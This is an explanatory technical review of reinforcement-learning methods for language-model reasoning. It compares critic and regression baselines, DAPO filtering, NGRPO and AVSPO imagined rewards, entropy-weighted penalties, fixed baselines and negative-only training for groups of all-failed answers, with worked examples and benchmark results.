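*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) calls critic-based training fragile and keeps the critic's predictions within the range of possible rewards. This prevents every answer to a prompt from getting a positive advantage when all of them fail. For example, if scores cannot go below −1 but the critic predicts −1.3, four failed answers can all get positive advantages, from +0.3 to +0.6. With this limit and direct training on the observed rewards, the method matched or outperformed a group-based baseline while using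 one response per prompt.

A well-trained critic also learns to expect failure, so its penalties fade as those of a running estimate do. It can predict failure even before the policy has tried a prompt, if similar prompts have failed. But it can distinguish parts of a failed response, because it makes a new estimate at every token. Suppose the estimate is 0.1 at the start of a response, rises to 0.6 after a promising first step, and falls back to 0.1 after a mistake, before the response fails with a reward of 0. There are two simple ways to compute the advantages of the three parts:

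| Part of the response | Final reward minus estimate | Change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Promising step | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Mistake | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Remainder | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Subtracting the critic's estimate from the final reward keeps the update unbiased even if the critic is wrong, because the estimate uses only the text before each part. Using the change in the estimate rewards the promising step and penalizes the mistake, but only if the critic's estimates are accurate for both. A parameter $\lambda$ blends the two methods, with $\lambda=1$ giving the first and $\lambda=0$ the second. At values below 1, the critic's errors can bias the update, so the argument in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) that imperfect value estimates leave the training objective unchanged holds in general only at $\lambda=1$.

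The critic estimates the rewards of the current policy, so its estimates become outdated each time the policy is updated. In its experiments, *$V_0$* (2026) gave a standard critic five passes of further training at each step to keep it current. The paper instead proposes a single value model that works for any policy, although this model estimates the reward only before the response begins.

### Reading the baseline from the policy itself

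Choi and colleagues get their baseline from a linear regression on the policy's activations and its uncertainty about each token. This takes far less compute than running a second large model.

Their experiments also show how much a biased baseline can lower accuracy. On seven mathematics benchmarks, the method averaged 50.1%, compared with 49.3% for PPO with a full-sized critic. When each response's baseline came from its own states instead of those of the other response to the prompt, the average fell to 40.7%. A confident response is more likely to be right, but it also gets a higher baseline, so it is reinforced less when it is right. This version sampled one response per prompt instead of two, but another version that did the same and used only the states from before the response averaged 47.5%. CoRPO's baseline also depends on the response's own reward, but its formula keeps the distortion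 small, whereas a baseline computed from the response's own states has no such limit.

In the main experiment, which used pass/fail rewards on six kinds of task, the predicted baseline beat a leave-one-out baseline by 1.7 points for one model and 1.6 for another. Both methods sampled two responses per prompt, so the gain comes from the better estimate. When both responses fail, the leave-one-out baseline is 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. With the predicted baseline, if the regression predicts a 20% chance of success, each failure gets an advantage of −0.2. These penalties shrink as the predictions for such prompts approach zero.

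The estimate needs no history for a new prompt, but it depends on how the policy represents difficulty, which changes during training. Choi and colleagues therefore refit the regression at every step on a buffer of recent responses. Every 40 steps they compared its predictions with the average reward of eight fresh responses, and the error stayed stable throughout training.

They leave open whether the method works for graded and noisier rewards, such as those from rubrics or judges. Their regression also only predicts values between 0 and 1. If a trainer applied it unchanged to a penalty scale, the prediction for the four failed answers could not fall below 0, and the baseline would act as a pass mark.

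## Learning when every answer fails

If a policy fails a competition problem eight times and a program gives every answer a 0, GRPO learns nothing from those answers. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that, in groups of 16 answers to the same problem, nearly 45% of groups contained only failures early in training, and about 35% did at the end.

CoRPO would penalize all eight answers, because its baseline never falls below the pass mark. Other methods discard the group, add imagined rewards to it, or look for differences that the grader did not record between the answers.

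### Sampling until the batch is full

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards uniform groups and draws more prompts until mixed groups fill the batch. If a share $u$ of all groups is uniform, filling the batch takes $1/(1-u)$ times as many answers, or twice as many when 50% of groups are uniform and five times as many when 80% are.

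The DAPO team added several changes to GRPO one after another while training a 32-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 42% with the earlier changes and then to 50% with the filter. The test has 30 problems, so the gain from the filter amounts to between two and three problems. They report that the extra sampling hardly affected total training time, because the few longest answers determine how long sampling takes in their system and the filtered run needed fewer updates.

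The filter looks less efficient when training is limited by the number of sampled answers. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with and without it. With the same number of answers, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 49.9% for GRPO and 35.1% with the filter, which left far fewer updates. With the same number of updates, which took roughly three to five times as many answers, the filtered run reached 49.6%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 31.1% with GRPO, 30.6% with the filter at an equal number of answers, and 32.9% with the filter at an equal number of updates.

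*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also found that the filter increased the computation needed without improving accuracy. It attributes this to the filter sometimes removing the right answers to a prompt and leaving the wrong ones. That explanation does not fit DAPO, which discards the whole group of answers to a prompt.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the filter biases training toward problems of medium difficulty, because hard problems rarely produce a mixed group. But GRPO without the filter would learn nothing from the discarded groups either, so the filter leaves an existing imbalance uncorrected. *Reinforce-Ada* instead varies the number of answers sampled per prompt, so that hard prompts get more chances to produce a success.

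Other methods try to make uniform groups rarer. *Prompt replay* (2026) reuses prompts that recently gave a useful signal, with fresh answers each time. Accuracy rose faster than in the baseline run but eventually leveled off at about the same value. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses each prompt's history to adjust the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. A prompt that has stopped producing mixed groups may produce them again if its answers are more varied. None of these methods learns from a group of failures once the policy has generated it.

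### An imagined perfect answer

*NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the failed group and adds one imaginary answer with the highest possible reward. That reward is used only to calculate the group's average and standard deviation.

With eight rewards of 0 and an imagined reward of 1, the average is 1/9 and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac19\Big[8\big(\tfrac19\big)^2+\big(\tfrac89\big)^2\Big]}\approx 0.314.$$

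Each failure then has an advantage of $-0.111/0.314$, or about −0.35. For a group of $G$ failures the result is $-1/\sqrt{G}$.

The imagined answer also changes the advantages in mixed groups:

| Right answers out of 8 | GRPO: right / wrong | NGRPO: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 0 | – / −0.35 |
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +1.87 / −0.53 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.89 / −1.12 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.35 / −2.83 |
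| 8 | 0 / – | 0 / – |

The paper's own examples give slightly smaller values because they use the sample standard deviation. When all eight answers are right, the imagined answer is no better than the rest and adding it changes nothing, so Nan and colleagues discard those groups.

Before the division by the spread, the imagined answer only raises the baseline. The average update for a prompt keeps its direction and is multiplied by $G/(G+1)$, for the same reason that including a response's own reward in the group average only shrinks the step. NGRPO therefore changes how much each prompt counts and which samples provide the learning signal, but the policy's goal on each prompt stays the same.

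Nan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO, DAPO and NGRPO, and gave each method a single score covering 1 to 256 attempts per problem. On AIME 2025, GRPO scored 28.3, DAPO 30.3 and NGRPO 31.3. On AMC23, another competition, GRPO scored 81.0, DAPO 83.4 and NGRPO 86.1.

Adding groups of failures accounts for only a quarter of this gain on AIME and a third on AMC. The rest came mainly from the heavier penalties and weaker rewards in mixed groups. Without the failed groups, but with the imagined answer and new clipping limits, NGRPO reached 30.5 on AIME and 84.4 on AMC. Using four imagined answers instead of one lowered the AIME score to 28.9.

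*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adjusts the number of imagined rewards to the state of training. The method, Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO), tracks the share of uniform groups in each batch and calls it the Advantage Collapse Rate. When the rate exceeds a moving threshold, each uniform group gets

$$K=\big\lceil G\sqrt{\text{collapse rate}}\,\big\rceil$$

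imagined rewards. For a group of failures these are evenly spaced values up to 0.1, and for a group of right answers they are evenly spaced values below 1.

With groups of eight and a collapse rate of 55%, $K$ is 6, and each failure gets an advantage of about −0.73. With only one imagined reward, as in NGRPO, the advantage would be −0.35. AVSPO therefore penalizes failures most heavily when uniform groups are most common. In the same batch, each answer in a uniformly correct group gets +0.73. Using 0.1 as the top value has practically no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

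Across models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, AVSPO reduced the collapse rate from 28–45% to 11–18%, a relative reduction of 58% to 63%, and raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points. The paper computes the collapse rate from real rewards only, so the drop means that the policy's answers themselves became more mixed. Counting imagined rewards would lower the rate even if the answers stayed the same, because a group with imagined rewards has nonzero advantages by construction.

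The collapse rate is also easy to monitor. Across 245 training runs, its value early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. But these runs differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, and a weak model on hard problems will have both a high collapse rate and a low final accuracy. The correlation makes the rate a useful warning sign, but it does not show that lowering the rate improves the model.

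### Penalizing some tokens more than others

In NGRPO and AVSPO, all eight failures get the same penalty on every token. Le and colleagues vary it with the policy's entropy, which is high where the policy spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low where it is nearly certain. Their method, RL-ZVP, leaves mixed groups to GRPO. In a uniform group, token $t$ with entropy $H_t$ gets the advantage

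$$A_t=\begin{cases}\alpha H_t & \text{if all answers are right,}\\ -\alpha\,(\max_k H_k-H_t) & \text{if all answers are wrong,}\end{cases}$$

where the maximum runs over the tokens of the same answer and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. If three tokens of a failed answer have entropies of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0, their penalties are 1.9, 1.5 and 0 times $\alpha$. Le and colleagues reason that high-entropy tokens are often the points where a line of reasoning branches, and that the policy should stay free to try those branches again.

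With the same number of sampled answers, RL-ZVP reached an average accuracy of 33.9% on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with 31.1% for GRPO, and 55.1% on the larger one, compared with 49.9%. RL-ZVP also reinforces groups in which every answer is right, so these figures do not isolate what the policy learned from failures.

Later comparisons are less favorable to RL-ZVP. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), it improved on a GRPO baseline by only 0.1 to 0.3 points for models with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) argues that entropy measures uncertainty rather than correctness, so the formula cannot distinguish a confused step from a promising one. When the researchers trained only on uniform groups, RL-ZVP averaged 61.3, while their own token-level measure, designed to track correctness, averaged 64.5.

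### A fixed baseline of one half

The simplest remedy ignores the group. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, set the advantage to

$$A=2r-1,$$

which is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. This is the same as subtracting a fixed baseline of one half and doubling the result.

They prove that penalizing a group of failures raises the pass rate on average, although no answer in the group is right. Let $p$ be the pass rate and $q=1-p$. The direction that makes a wrong answer more likely averages $-\nabla p/q$, so a penalty of 1 contributes $+\nabla p/q$. Since all $G$ answers fail with probability $q^G$, the average contribution of such groups is

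$$q^G\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{q}=q^{G-1}\nabla p=\frac1G\,\nabla\big(1-q^G\big).$$

The expression in the last brackets is the chance that at least one of $G$ answers is right. If the policy never succeeds, the average push is zero and the penalties add only noise.

Nie and colleagues tested the idea on GSM8K with a 9-billion-parameter model that solved 25.5% of the test before training. They call their comparison method DrGRPO, but unlike the original Dr. GRPO, it divides by the spread after subtracting the group average.

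| Group size | Group average | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

Each figure is an average over seven runs, except the one for the fixed baseline with groups of eight, which is an average over five. With groups of four, the worst run with the fixed baseline scored 64.6% and the best run with the group average scored 30.6%, so chance does not explain the gap.

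However, the gap may not reflect mathematical ability. When the team sampled up to 512 tokens per answer on 200 of the test questions, the untrained model solved 81.4% on the first attempt. Its 25.5% on the main test probably reflects the required answer format or a length limit more than its arithmetic. In the sampled evaluation, the model trained with the group average reached 85.3% and the one trained with the fixed baseline reached 93.2%, with one model trained per method.

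The batches were also tiny, with four groups per update. In one logged run that used the group average, 69% of groups were uniform. If groups are uniform independently of one another, about 23% of that run's updates contained no signal. A run with hundreds of groups per update would not have this problem.

Results on other tests were mixed. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, models trained with groups of eight averaged 29.3% with the fixed baseline (43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2% in three runs) and 32.3% with the group average. A 2-billion-parameter model stayed at 17.4% on GSM8K, as the theory predicts if it almost never solves most of the problems. The fixed baseline seems useful when groups are small and the policy sometimes succeeds, but there is little evidence beyond GSM8K.

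### Training on failures alone

If penalties on failures raise the pass rate, rewards for successes may not be necessary. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model only on its wrong answers, each with a reward of −1. Another run used only right answers, each with a reward of +1. They also tried a weighted version that keeps both but multiplies the reward for right answers by 0.1. The table gives pass@k for $k=1$ and $k=256$, in percent:

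| Training | MATH, $k=1$ | MATH, $k=256$ | AIME 2025, $k=1$ | AIME 2025, $k=256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, right answers × 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training only on penalties for wrong answers nearly matched GRPO on the first attempt and never fell below the untrained model at any number of attempts $k$. Training only on right answers raised first-attempt accuracy, but when allowed many attempts, the model did worse than before training because its answers had become too similar.

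The AIME figures at 256 attempts are fragile, since 53.3% and 46.7% are only two problems apart, 16 and 14 out of 30. Zhu and colleagues found the weighted version ahead of GRPO, but when Nan and colleagues trained it themselves, it solved 50.0% at 256 attempts and GRPO solved 53.3%. On the larger MATH test, both teams found the weighted version about one point ahead of GRPO at 256 attempts.

Apart from an overall factor, each scheme is ordinary pass/fail training with a different constant baseline, so the average update on any prompt has the same direction, before clipping and any averaging over length:

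| Training | Right | Wrong | Equivalent baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nie and colleagues | +1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Both, right answers × 0.1 | +0.1 | −1 | 0.91 |
| Wrong answers only | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The results must therefore differ because of what happens in finite samples and over many steps. They fit Chung and colleagues' finding that policies explore more under a high baseline than under a low one. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the loss of variety during training mainly to tokens with positive advantages.

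The baseline also affects where training is noisy. With penalties only, the average squared advantage equals the failure rate $q$, compared with $pq$ for a baseline set to the true pass rate $p$. The two are nearly equal at a pass rate of 98%, but at 2% the average is 50 times larger with penalties only. Penalties alone therefore give a precise training signal on problems the policy mostly solves, but a very noisy one on problems where nearly every answer fails.

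### Where the freed probability goes

With a penalty of 1, the logit of the sampled token $y$ falls by $1-\pi_y$, and the logit of every other token $v$ rises by its probability $\pi_v$. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the policy shifts toward alternatives that already had relatively high probability.

Suppose the policy must write a number and has four candidates. It samples the first, which is wrong, and makes one update with a step size of 1:

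| Candidate | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, sampled and wrong | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.32 |
| Second | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.43 |
| Third | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.19 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.06 |

The second candidate held 60% of the remaining probability and gets about 76% of what the first one loses. If the second candidate is correct, the penalty works almost as well as a direct reward. If the fourth is correct, most of the probability taken from the first goes to another wrong answer, which the policy also has to sample and be penalized for.

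A strong starting model therefore matters. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode switched off. Penalties alone brought it to 94.0% on MATH, close to the 94.5% it scores in thinking mode, while training on right answers alone brought no improvement. The model could already reason better than it usually did with thinking mode off, so the penalties did not have to teach it a new skill.

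By the same formula, penalties barely change routine text. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.99, a penalty lowers its logit by only 0.01, so the model keeps common grammar even though it appears in wrong answers. Penalties have a larger effect on steps the policy is less certain about. Penalizing a wrong solution therefore also makes its sound steps less likely, which can lower the probability of right solutions that use the same steps. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that penalties on wrong answers sometimes limited the increase in the probability of right ones, or even lowered it.

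### Too much negative weight

GRPO keeps rewards and penalties in balance, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, examine what this balance does to answers that the policy did not sample. If each possible answer $b$ has its own logit and the step size is 1, one group changes that logit by

$$\Delta h_b=A_b-C\,\pi_b,$$

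where $A_b$ is the advantage of the answer, or zero if the group does not contain it, and $C$ is the sum of all advantages in the group. Under GRPO $C$ is zero, so the logits of unsampled answers stay where they are. If penalties outweigh rewards, $C$ is negative and every unsampled answer gains in proportion to its probability.

Yu and colleagues call this exploration, but it does little for answers the policy rarely writes, including correct ones. In NGRPO's group of eight failures, $C$ is −2.83, so an unsampled answer with a probability of 10% gains 0.28, while one with a probability of 0.1% gains 0.003.

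To test the balance, they divided GRPO's positive advantages by 10 in one run and multiplied them by 10 in another. Weaker rewards gave better results than GRPO on all three mathematics tests, and the lead grew with the number of attempts. Stronger rewards did not improve results and made the answers less varied. But with the weaker rewards, entropy rose throughout training, and the number of problems that the policy failed on every attempt suddenly increased near the end.

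Yu and colleagues suggest that confident wrong answers displace right ones, and their formula shows how. Suppose a group has one right answer and seven wrong ones, and the right answer's advantage is divided by 10, to +0.26. The sum $C$ is then −2.38. If the right answer has a probability of 2%, its logit rises by 0.31. The logit of a wrong answer with a probability of 15% rises more, by 0.36, when that answer is missing from the group, as it is in about 31% of such groups. Under GRPO, the right answer's logit would rise by 2.65 and the missing wrong answer's would not change.

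Nan and colleagues saw a similar collapse with the weighted scheme of +0.1 and −1. In one run, the number of fully solved problems dropped sharply and wrong answers rose sharply, although another run of the same method remained stable. They found that a larger penalty relative to the reward made training less stable, while a smaller one reduced exploration. NGRPO limits the risk of collapse by dividing by the spread and by clipping decreases in a token's probability earlier than increases. It stops lowering the probability once it falls below 0.84 times its old value, but lets it rise to 1.24 times that value.

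Yu and colleagues conclude that the balance should change during training. Their results support this for rewards that are weak throughout training, which help at first but later destabilize the policy. Nie and colleagues used equal weights of +1 and −1 and saw no collapse on GSM8K, but their runs lasted only 200 steps and varied widely in final accuracy.

The choice of which failures to penalize may matter as much as the size of the penalty. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that a model learns much more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and trains a separate model to write plausible but wrong solutions. A group of eight failures with identical rewards may contain both near misses and random wrong answers, and the uniform penalties treat them the same.

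If the policy has no plausible alternative, only outside information can supply one. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) studies distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher's token probabilities. On prompts where all the student's answers fail, the teacher's signal mostly lowers the probability of what the student wrote. The method therefore also trains the student to imitate complete, correct solutions written by the teacher, but only on those prompts. Distillation can also lower a student's score. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, a distillation method scored 23.2 on text tasks with a 0.8-billion-parameter student, below both GRPO at 28.7 and the untrained student at 25.2.
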